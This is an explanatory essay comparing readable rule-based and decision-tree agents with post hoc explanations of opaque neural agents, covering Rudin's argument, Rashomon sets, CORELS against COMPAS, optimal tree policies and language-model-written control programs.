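# Simple rule-based agents versus post hoc explanations of opaque ones

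## Readable agents, opaque agents and explanations: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Examples include game-playing programs, delivery robots and self-driving cars. Many of the most capable agents choose their actions with a neural network, a calculation with too many small steps for anyone to follow from beginning to end. People who rely on such an agent, or have to answer for it, often want to know why it acts as it does. Researchers can help in two broad ways. One is to restrict the agent to a form that people can read, such as a short program or a short decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an action). The other is to leave the opaque agent as it is and estimate afterwards what its actions depend on, for example by changing its inputs. Two compromises are to copy an opaque agent into a readable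 one and to build readable parts into a large network.

### Agents, policies and opacity

An agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to actions. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error. Their actions bring numerical rewards, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

A policy can be simple enough to run with a pocket calculator. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes one for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Three lines of arithmetic score each possible action as a weighted sum of the car's position and speed plus a constant, and the program takes the action with the highest score.

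A model is opaque when its computation is too large or too tangled for a person to follow, even with full access to it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) distinguish this from secrecy in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula private, though its documentation suggests that the formula is not especially complicated. Publishing the formula would solve that problem, but a company can publish every weight of a neural network that controls a robot and still leave readers unable to say why the robot turned left.

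A policy is interpretable by design when its developers restrict it, before or during training, to a form that lets people read all of its computation, or at least a stated part. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure as a minimisation in which the developer picks, from a family of candidate models, the one with the lowest value of average error + C × penalty. The penalty measures how hard the model is to read, and C sets how much error the developer will accept for a more readable model. For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answer. Other kinds of data need other penalties, since an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be sparse but hardly easier to understand.

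A post hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of a finished model's behaviour that a separate tool produces without changing the model.

### Four strategies

Agents built from rules are at the readable end of the range. The developer decides in advance that the policy will be a tree, a list of rules, an equation or a program, and searches for a good policy of that form. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and counts 54 that learn an understandable policy directly. That count is a little high, because 20 of the 54 concern hierarchical policies, which split a task into sub-tasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability.

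To copy an opaque agent that already works, the developer runs it, records which action it chooses in each state, and fits a decision tree or a program to the records. Training a smaller or simpler model to imitate a larger one in this way is called distillation. Saulières counts 34 works on readable copies, half of which use decision trees.

Researchers disagree about how to classify copying. Saulières puts it under interpretable policies, alongside directly learned rules, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025), a study of language models, lists it among post hoc methods. Both classifications make sense, because the answer depends on how the developer uses the copy. If the tree replaces the network, people can read the agent that is acting, but if the network stays in control, the tree is only a description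 of it and may be wrong.

A large network can be built so that people can read some of its parts, but not all of them. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts through which the prediction must pass. A robot with a camera might first compute "obstacle near" and "moving fast", and then decide whether to brake from those two values alone. People can read the last step, but not how the camera image became "obstacle near". *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that to count as built in, such a part must lie on the path of computation that produces the output, so that changing it directly changes the output. Some designs add a side channel, an extra route by which information reaches the output without passing through the named concepts. This protects performance, but the concepts no longer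 account for everything the network does.

People may still misread a part that passes that test. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Its example is attention, the mechanism by which a language network weights the words of a text as it combines them. Some researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

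The remaining strategy is to explain the opaque agent from outside. The most common form is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, are one popular way to compute these scores. Explaining an agent from outside is attractive because it doesn't sacrifice performance, as Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. But Lipton also describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another, trained on human players' explanations, put reasons into words. Such reasons can sound right even when they have little to do with how the agent chose.

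### Following one decision and grasping the whole

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do on a given input. A large decision tree can be easy to simulate on one input but hard to check as a whole. Suppose a tree asks twelve yes/no questions on every path from top to bottom. It has 4,095 questions and 4,096 leaves, or 8,191 nodes in all. A reader can find out what it does in one situation by answering twelve questions, which takes a minute or so. To find out whether it ever does something dangerous, the reader may have to go through the whole tree.

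Lipton therefore separates two senses of the word, one based on the computation needed for a single prediction and the other on the total size of the model. He concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model in a readable form also has to be small, which is why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

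Kohler and colleagues tried to measure both senses of simulatability without human subjects. They distilled neural-network agents into roughly 40,000 smaller policies in the form of linear formulas, two kinds of tree, and small networks. They then rewrote the policies as plain Python programs that carry out one operation after another. They used the time a program took to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following a decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees ran faster than networks, but networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. Running time is a crude proxy for human effort, so these results are weak evidence of how hard people would find the programs. They do show that the ranking of trees and networks can reverse depending on which sense of simulatability is measured.

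### Performance, fidelity and faithfulness

A model can be readable and still perform badly or describe another model incorrectly. Performance is how well an agent does its task, measured by the reward it collects or, for a model that only predicts, by its accuracy. Fidelity is how often a copy or explanation gives the same output as the model it stands for. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation identifies what the model's output depends on.

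High fidelity does not guarantee good performance. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports experiments in which simple linear copies closely tracked a neural network's outputs but predicted the real quantity worse than the network did. In some cases they also did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

The distinction between fidelity and faithfulness causes more confusion, partly because the literature uses the two words loosely and sometimes interchangeably. An invented example shows the difference. A delivery robot has three yes/no inputs: whether an obstacle is near, whether the robot is moving fast, and whether a warning lamp is on. In all the recorded data, the lamp is on exactly when an obstacle is near. Obstacle and speed are independent, and each is "yes" half the time. The robot's controller is a neural network that nobody can read. It brakes when the lamp is on and the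 robot is moving fast, and it ignores the obstacle reading.

An engineer who has only the records proposes the rule "brake if an obstacle is near and the robot is moving fast". The table compares the rule with the opaque agent in all eight possible situations.

| Obstacle near | Moving fast | Lamp on | Share of records | Opaque agent | Engineer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 25% | drives on | drives on |
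| no | yes | no | 25% | drives on | drives on |
| yes | no | yes | 25% | drives on | drives on |
| yes | yes | yes | 25% | brakes | brakes |
| yes | yes | no | 0% | drives on | brakes |
| no | yes | yes | 0% | brakes | drives on |
| yes | no | no | 0% | drives on | drives on |
| no | no | yes | 0% | drives on | drives on |

The rule matches every recorded decision, so its fidelity on the records is 100 per cent, but it still misstates which inputs the agent uses. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts tests of faithfulness by whether they check for leaving out an input that matters, naming one that does not, or both. The engineer's rule makes both errors, since it omits the lamp and names the obstacle. The rule is right about speed, which is a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

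More records of the same kind would not help, because as long as lamp and obstacle go together, "lamp and fast" and "obstacle and fast" fit equally well, and the data give a tree-learning program no basis for choosing between them. An intervention, which means setting an input by hand while holding the rest fixed, would help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats observed association and intervention as distinct types of evidence for this reason. With the robot moving fast and an obstacle in front of it, the engineer switches the lamp off, and the robot stops braking. When the engineer instead switches the obstacle reading off and leaves the lamp on, the robot still brakes.

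The error matters when the bulb burns out, because the opaque agent then never brakes. It fails in every situation that calls for braking, a quarter of all situations. The engineer's rule would have braked correctly throughout if it had been installed as the controller. So the rule is a misleading explanation of the opaque agent, even though it would make a better agent.

Something similar happens in real experiments. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive by imitating a person and can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. To test the idea, the researchers added the previous action to what networks could observe in standard control problems and video games. All the networks, with or without this information, reached almost zero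 error on recorded decisions kept back from training. When the networks took control, those with the extra information needed far more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely.

People can make the engineer's mistake too. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and wrongly concluded that race was important in COMPAS itself. They add that it remains unclear how COMPAS depends on race.

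*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for large language models, although it compares separately trained models rather than copies. The researchers gave eleven models yes/no questions about short passages, then deleted the text one sentence at a time and measured how far each deletion moved the answer. They scored the agreement between two models by r², which is 1 when one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's. The median was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. Some of that gap arises because two models' answers agree when both are right. The gap narrowed once the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it could reverse where both models had answered correctly.

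### Where the positions divide

One dispute is over how much performance an agent loses when its policy is readable. A readable braking rule doesn't make the robot perform worse, because three yes/no inputs leave so little to learn. The loss is much less clear for an agent that works from camera images or hundreds of measurements. If it is almost zero, there is little reason to keep the opaque agent, and Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models wherever possible. Doboszewski and Elder doubt that reading the model is always necessary. Writing about astronomy, they hold that users can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining how it works, provided that other methods independently check its results.

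The two approaches also differ in faithfulness. Eight trials are enough to show what the robot does in every situation. An agent with thirty yes/no inputs has more than a billion possible situations, so a tool that explains it from outside has to try a sample and estimate the rest, and nobody has the true answer to check the estimate against. How often are such explanations wrong, and can their users tell?

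Explanations and readable rules may still not help people understand an agent. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works. A short rule list could be perfectly accurate and still leave its readers no better at predicting what the agent will do next.

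## The case for using only models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against explaining opaque models after the fact in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She writes about models that make one prediction at a time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, but the same reasoning can apply to an agent's policy. Her argument has five steps:

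1. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, and nobody would need the opaque model any more.
2. An explanation that does not always match is sometimes wrong.
3. When a decision affects someone's liberty, health or income, such errors matter.
4. A readable model that is just as accurate usually exists.
5. So people should use the readable model.

Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the opaque model 90 per cent of the time. It is wrong about the model in the other 10 per cent of cases, and a user can't tell which those are. She concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

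Rudin also has practical objections to opaque models that would hold even if the explanations were right. COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but she suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, many of which people type in by hand. If they get 1 per cent of the entries wrong and the mistakes are independent, 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain a mistake, compared with 3 per cent for a model with three inputs. This last objection favours models with few inputs, whether or not people can read them.

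### Explanations that are true but incomplete

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the opaque model's behaviour. On that definition, the first two steps are hard to dispute. But an explanation can also be a statement about the model, and such a statement can be true without being complete.

The braking robot from the previous section has three yes/no inputs, which allow eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible controllers. If the engineer has seen only that the robot brakes when an obstacle is near, it is moving fast and the warning lamp is on, 128 controllers remain possible. The engineer switches the lamp off and the robot drives on, which leaves 64. With the lamp back on and the obstacle reading switched off, the robot brakes, which leaves 32.

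The engineer now knows that the lamp reading changes the output when the robot is moving fast towards an obstacle. That statement couldn't replace the controller, since 32 different controllers still fit the evidence, but it does tell the engineer what will happen in that situation if the bulb burns out. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes a standard that fits this case: an explanation should add information about the model beyond the prediction itself.

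Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to Rudin in a similar way, arguing that an explanation can help doctors work with a model even if it doesn't reproduce the model's reasoning. People already rely on human experts, whose stated reasons often differ from the process that led to their judgement. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. The comparison with science is imperfect, because scientists often know roughly where an idealisation fails, while users of an explanation often don't. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) more cautiously proposes treating explanations of single decisions as hypotheses about the model and then testing them, as the engineer did with the lamp.

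Rudin's own paper gives an example of a useful partial explanation. A neural network that read chest x-rays was relying on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and described the x-ray machine rather than the patient. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. A hospital would want to know that the word affects the output, no matter how much else the explanation left out.

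So an explanation does not have to be wrong, but several of Rudin's other objections still hold. A true explanation can leave out what its user needs to know. She shows two saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a picture a network relied on. One is supposed to show why the picture might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute, but they look almost the same. They show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

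Whoever gives a post hoc explanation also has to choose which true statements to report. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposed interests, as a lender and a rejected applicant might. Many explanations can fit a single decision, so the lender can pick one that suits it, and the applicant has no way to detect this. With a readable model, the applicant could see the whole calculation.

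Rudin's inference from an untrustworthy explanation to an untrustworthy model is weaker, because people can have other grounds for trusting a model, such as the independent checks that Doboszewski and Elder describe in astronomy. But if a readable model is equally accurate, there is little reason to accept a partial explanation of an opaque one. So the argument depends mainly on the claim that an equally accurate readable model usually exists.

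### The Rashomon set

Rudin defends that claim by arguing that limited data rarely singles out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If many different models are about equally good, one of them may well be readable.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this idea precise. Let F be a family of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the average error of model f on the training data, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest error. For a small margin θ, the Rashomon set is

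R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

If the best model has an error of 10 per cent and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the family with an error of at most 11 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to this set:

Rashomon ratio = V(R(F, θ)) / V(F),

where V measures the size of a set of models. In a finite family, V can simply count them, so 1,000 good models out of 100,000 give a ratio of 1 per cent.

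To show why the ratio matters, the researchers start with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a fraction r of the complex models is good, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen models is good is about 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. With 500 simple models, that chance is over 99 per cent if 1 per cent of the complex models are good, but about 0.5 per cent if only one in 100,000 is.

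The researchers also give an argument based on distance, because real families of simple models are not random samples. Suppose that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ of it, and that the errors of two models differ by at most K times the distance between them. Then each good complex model has a simple neighbour whose error is at most Kδ higher. A large Rashomon set can contain many good complex models that are far apart, each with its own simple neighbour, so it should contain many simple models too.

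This argument depends largely on the assumption about neighbours. If it holds, one excellent complex model is enough to guarantee a simple one that is nearly as good. A large set adds more candidates, which helps when only some of the complex models have simple neighbours.

Whether they do depends on the problem. Semenova and colleagues list known results on how well simple functions can approximate complex ones. One result covers functions that, like a decision tree's output, are constant within each of N regions. When these approximate a smooth function of d inputs, the guaranteed maximum error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many regions, which is 8 times as many with three inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten. Real problems may need far fewer regions than this worst-case guarantee implies, but it gives no reason to expect a small tree to come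 close to a good model that works from thousands of pixels.

In these theorems, "simple" means only that a model belongs to a smaller or less flexible family, which doesn't guarantee that people can read it. A proof that a good readable model exists also doesn't show how to find it, and finding it can be a very hard computational problem.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and that some are impossible to check because they concern the model's error on all possible data. They suggest an indirect test instead. If several standard algorithms of different kinds perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is worth the effort. The search could still fail, because all the good models might be unreadable.

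### Why noisy outcomes help

Different algorithms often perform equally well on records about people. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute this to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome a model tries to predict. For example, two people may leave prison with identical records, and one may find a job while the other is arrested again.

Noise brings models' error rates closer together. Suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ. A model that had error e now has error e + ρ(1 − 2e). With ρ = 0.2, an error of 10 per cent rises to 26 per cent and an error of 11.5 per cent rises to 26.9 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.9. If 10 per cent was the best error in the family and the margin θ is one percentage point, the worse model was outside the Rashomon set before the noise and is now inside it.

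The true gap between the models depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcome itself is partly random, no model can predict that part, and the gap is only 0.9 points. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the better model is still 1.5 points better at predicting what actually happened, and the recording errors only make the gap look smaller.

The researchers describe a longer route from noise to simple models, which runs through the choices of the person building them:

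1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. In the example above, the variance of the better model's errors, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Training error then becomes a poorer guide to error on new data.
3. The analyst notices this when testing the model on held-back data, and switches to a simpler family, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models is close to the best.

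The researchers proved the last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it on 19 datasets. The explanation is partly circular, because the analyst switches to simpler models only after they do better on held-back data. But learning theory gives a reason to expect that result when outcomes are noisy. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that worked best on held-back data fell.

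Rudin had seen this in practice in New York City, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from messy records going back to the nineteenth century. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she recalls that complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which scores each case with a weighted sum. Power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the question. She says this improved accuracy. If so, comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset can understate the value of a readable model, because the comparison leaves out improvements people make after reading the model.

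Rudin limits this argument in the same paper. She separates noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair, however hard the chair is for a program to find. She puts computer vision and language in the second group and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there. In her earlier paper, she was more hopeful about vision because some networks with readable parts had come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones.

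A robot that steers by camera has to solve a vision problem of this kind, so the argument from noise does little to support using a readable model there. The theory also assumes that each training example comes independently from the same source. But an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a readable policy that is almost as accurate as an opaque one on recorded decisions can still drift into situations that the records don't cover. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much reward readable agents lose, and a later section covers them.

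### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known example from Rudin's side involves predicting whether someone will be arrested again, which is a noisy problem. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote, describes CORELS, a program that learns short lists of if-then rules. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score on the error-plus-penalty formula from the previous section, using the number of rules as the penalty. If the weight C is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS calculates, for each unfinished list, a lower limit on the score of any list that begins that way. If the limit is worse than the best score so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its continuations.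 When no unfinished lists are left, the best list it has found is certain to be the best of its kind on the training data.

The researchers ran CORELS on records from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had used in its investigation of COMPAS. One of the resulting lists predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
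- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For people whose records were not used to train CORELS, its lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, so each was wrong for about a third of them. Accuracy varied between test groups with a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points, so the half-point difference means very little. Angelino and colleagues conclude that the two are about equally accurate.

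Part of the list's appeal is that it is easy to criticise. A defence lawyer could point out in court that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 24-year-old man with three. Being readable doesn't make it fair, however. The list doesn't include race, yet the researchers found that its errors followed a similar racial pattern to those of COMPAS.

The comparison is limited evidence for Rudin's general claim, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and its secret formula is probably fairly simple. The match with COMPAS shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but it doesn't show that three rules can predict as well as a large neural network. In the same paper, CORELS also matched random forests on these data. That result is more relevant because a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and is much harder to read.

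The test also favours CORELS in some ways. CORELS was trained on records from the same county as the test cases, so the result doesn't show how well its rules would work elsewhere. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, while the CORELS rule list gives only a yes or no, so comparing their accuracy ignores the finer distinctions in the COMPAS score. Readable models can make such distinctions too. Rudin describes one with five items, each worth plus or minus one point, whose totals correspond to risks between 11.9 and 95.3 per cent.

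ProPublica concluded that race matters in COMPAS, even after allowing for criminal history and sex. Northpointe, the company that created COMPAS, rejected the claim of racial bias. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that ProPublica's analysis assumed the score changes by the same amount with each year of age.

To test that assumption, they looked at the lowest score at each age. The people with these scores often had no criminal history, so age should account for most of the score. The lowest scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that, whereas they would lie on a straight line if age had a constant effect. After subtracting this effect, the researchers no longer needed race to account for the scores.

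They don't claim to have settled the matter. They had none of the answers to the 22 questions about education, work and drug use, and only the company can check their reconstruction. Their analysis is itself a post hoc explanation of a model they couldn't inspect. It is useful even though it covers only part of the formula, and this supports the reply to Rudin's first step.

### A proposed rule for opaque models

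Rudin suggests a legal ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model with the same performance exists. She expects companies to resist, because they can charge for each use of a secret model but would struggle to charge for three rules that a judge can memorise. She proposes paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then releasing it to the public. She also warns that the ban could discourage useful investment if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

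Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rudin takes the regulation to require an explanation but not an interpretable model, and she finds it unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate. Angelino and colleagues had read the EU rules as requiring interpretable predictions. Both readings predate the EU's AI Act, so neither covers what that law requires.

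Her rule would also be hard to enforce. A company could search for a readable model, fail to find one and claim that none exists. The certificate from CORELS would not prove that claim, since it covers only rule lists built from a given set of conditions, and a different kind of readable model might do better. Rudin also offers a weaker rule that avoids this problem by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Courts and hospitals could then see how much accuracy the opaque model adds and decide whether to use it.

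## Building rule-based agents directly

CORELS can prove that its rule list is the best of its kind because the court records stay the same whichever list it tries. An agent's rules are harder to optimise because the rules affect which situations the agent meets next. If a delivery robot always turns left at the first corner, it never needs a rule for the street on the right. Researchers have three main ways to find a readable policy without copying an opaque one. They can solve for the best small tree exactly, train a tree with the gradient methods used for neural networks, or search through programs, which language models can now write.

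### The best tree of a given size

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) presents the exact approach. A Markov decision process fully describes a task in mathematical terms by listing every state, every action, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward for each step and the probability of starting in each state. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward after t steps counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

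For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes a in s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. If r(s, a) is the average reward for that action, the best policy maximises

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to one constraint for each state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ → s | a) · x(s′, a), where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a.

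The constraint requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there, p₀(s), plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Every expression in the problem is a weighted sum, so standard software can solve it quickly. But the resulting policy may need a separate rule for every state.

Vos and Verwer therefore add variables that force the policy to be a tree. These variables record the test at each node, the branch each state takes there and the action at each leaf. Because they can only be 0 or 1, the problem becomes an integer program, which is much harder to solve.

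The braking robot shows how a tree can become arithmetic. Suppose the tree asks whether the lamp is on and then whether the robot is moving fast, and consider the leaf that a state reaches with two yeses. Let d₁ and d₂ be 1 for yes and 0 for no, let c be 1 if the leaf's action is "brake", and let π be 1 if the policy brakes in that state. The constraint is

d₁ + d₂ + c − 2 ≤ π.

If all three values on the left are 1, the left side is 1, so π has to be 1. If any is 0, the left side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect. A last constraint, x(s, a) ≤ M · π(s, a), stops the agent from taking actions that the tree doesn't choose. M is 1/(1 − γ), the total of all discounted visits (1 + γ + γ² + …), so this constraint never limits an action that the tree chooses.

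The solver keeps the best tree it has found so far and an upper limit on how well any tree of that depth could perform. When the two are within 0.01 per cent of each other, it has proved that no tree of that depth can do better by more than that margin. This guarantee covers only the task as described, so another tree may be better if the real transition probabilities are different. A deeper tree may be better even if they are the same.

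Searching over whole trees also avoids a weakness of ordinary tree-learning programs, which choose one condition at a time. In one test problem, the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, so checking either condition alone doesn't help. The solver found the best tree for this problem and proved it optimal in about 50 seconds.

Vos and Verwer tried 13 small problems with trees of depth 3, which contain at most seven questions. Within two hours the solver had proved its tree optimal for that depth in seven of the problems, and its trees came close to the best unrestricted policy in eight. It took two seconds on a grid with 16 states. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent has 2,424 states, which required 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, and after two hours the solver's tree was only 43 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play. Solving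 time depends on more than the number of states. The solver finished blackjack, with 533 states, in about seven minutes but ran out of time on a computer-maintenance problem with 128.

In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the size of the program, and each state adds variables and constraints to it. LunarLander, a standard test in which an agent lands a spacecraft, has six continuous readings and two yes/no readings. Dividing each continuous reading into just ten levels would give four million states. The method also needs every transition probability in advance, while imitation methods such as VIPER, which the next section covers, need only a simulator.

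### Training trees by gradient

Reinforcement learning usually improves a neural network by following a gradient, adjusting each weight in the direction that raises the expected reward. A decision tree provides little useful gradient, because moving a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves the decision unchanged for most states and flips it for a few.

One solution is to train a soft tree and harden it afterwards. Each node of a soft tree weighs several inputs together and sends the state partly left and partly right, so small changes in the tree's parameters have small effects. Silva and colleagues proposed such a method in 2020. After training, it converts each node to a test that compares a single input with a sharp threshold.

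The conversion can discard an input that the decision depends on. In an invented example, a soft node favours braking when 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × nearness is above 0.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. A slow robot right next to an obstacle, with speed 0.3 and nearness 1, gets a sum of 0.58 and brakes. To harden the node, the developer keeps only speed, the input with the larger weight, and divides 0.5 by 0.6 to get the test "is speed above 0.83?" The slow robot fails this test, so it doesn't brake and hits the obstacle. A lower threshold would fix this case, but no threshold on speed alone can reproduce a decision that also depends on nearness.

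The reward a soft tree earns in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the hardened tree will perform well. Vos and Verwer also ran Silva and colleagues' method on their 13 problems, but left it out of the comparison because its hardened trees did no better than random actions. This was one group's attempt on small problems, so it doesn't show that the method fails everywhere.

SYMPOL, which Marton and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the conversion. Whenever the agent acts, the tree applies hard tests, each on a single input. The training program treats these sharp steps as smooth curves only when it works out how to adjust the tree, a trick known as a straight-through estimator. People therefore read the same tree that collected the rewards during training. However, the gradients are only approximate, and training can settle on a mediocre tree without any sign that a better one exists.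 SYMPOL doesn't need a list of states or their probabilities, so it can be used on tasks far too large for the integer program.

### Searching through programs

A program can express things that a small tree can't, such as arithmetic and memory, but there are far too many programs to try them all. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) keeps the search manageable by using a tiny language built for factory scheduling. Its programs are if-else statements that end in one of five standard rules, such as "do the shortest task first". Each condition is a weighted sum of five measures, such as the share of machines that are free. An outer search makes random changes to a program's structure, and an inner search tunes the weights, using a statistical model of earlier results to decide which weights to try next.

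One of the resulting programs uses two conditions, with twelve numbers in total, to choose between three scheduling rules. A factory manager can see which three rules it uses and calculate which one applies now. It's harder to see why the share of free machines has a weight of −0.84 in the first condition and 1.66 in the second. The researchers picked the five measures and the rules in advance, so the search can't find a strategy that needs another measure.

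Language models can write ordinary Python, so nobody has to design a special language first. PromptPO, the method in Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, works like this:

1. The researchers give a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, a description of what the agent observes and what it can do, along with the code that calculates the reward. They leave out how actions change the environment.
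2. The model writes a function that summarises an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The summary might include the average and lowest values of quantities that affect the reward.
3. The model writes ten candidate policies, and PromptPO runs each one in the environment.
4. PromptPO sends the model the results of the best candidate, and the model writes a few sentences comparing it with earlier attempts.
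5. The model writes new candidates with the earlier best programs and comparisons in view, and the process repeats from step 3.

The language model's own weights never change. All the learning is in the text of the programs and the comments on them.

PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning baseline in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as many steps in the environment. Two of the 15 are grid mazes that neither method solved, so 13 is a fairer count of its successes. In both mazes, the agent must visit two special cells in the right order before it reaches the goal. When the researchers told the model about these cells in one of the mazes, it wrote a nearly optimal policy.

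All four losses were in MuJoCo, a simulator in which the agent controls a body by setting the torque at each joint. PromptPO did well with a simulated robot arm whose actions specify where the gripper should move. In both settings it wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further something is from its target. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that language models are poor at fine continuous control, and note that developers can sometimes avoid the problem by redefining the actions.

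### A landing program

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an older model, to write programs for LunarLander. Their system keeps a population of candidate programs, and the model rewrites and combines the better ones. With about 45 calls to the model, the version that reported how and why landings failed reached an average reward of 66.6, while two versions with less feedback reached 9.1 and 6.2. This suggests that feedback quality matters a great deal, although scores varied widely between runs.

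A longer run of about 200 calls produced a 59-line program. In simplified form, it works as follows, with heights and speeds in the simulator's own units:

- **Above height 0.6:** if the craft is falling faster than 1.0, fire the main engine. Otherwise, if it is tilted or turning to one side, fire a side engine to correct it.
- **Between 0.2 and 0.6:** if it is falling faster than 0.5, fire the main engine. Otherwise, correct sideways drift first and tilt second.
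- **At 0.2 or below:** if it is falling faster than 0.2, fire the main engine. Otherwise, if it is more than 0.1 to the side of the pad, fire a side engine.
- **In all other cases:** do nothing.

A reader can tell without running these rules that braking always takes priority over steering, and that tilt doesn't affect the chosen action near the ground.

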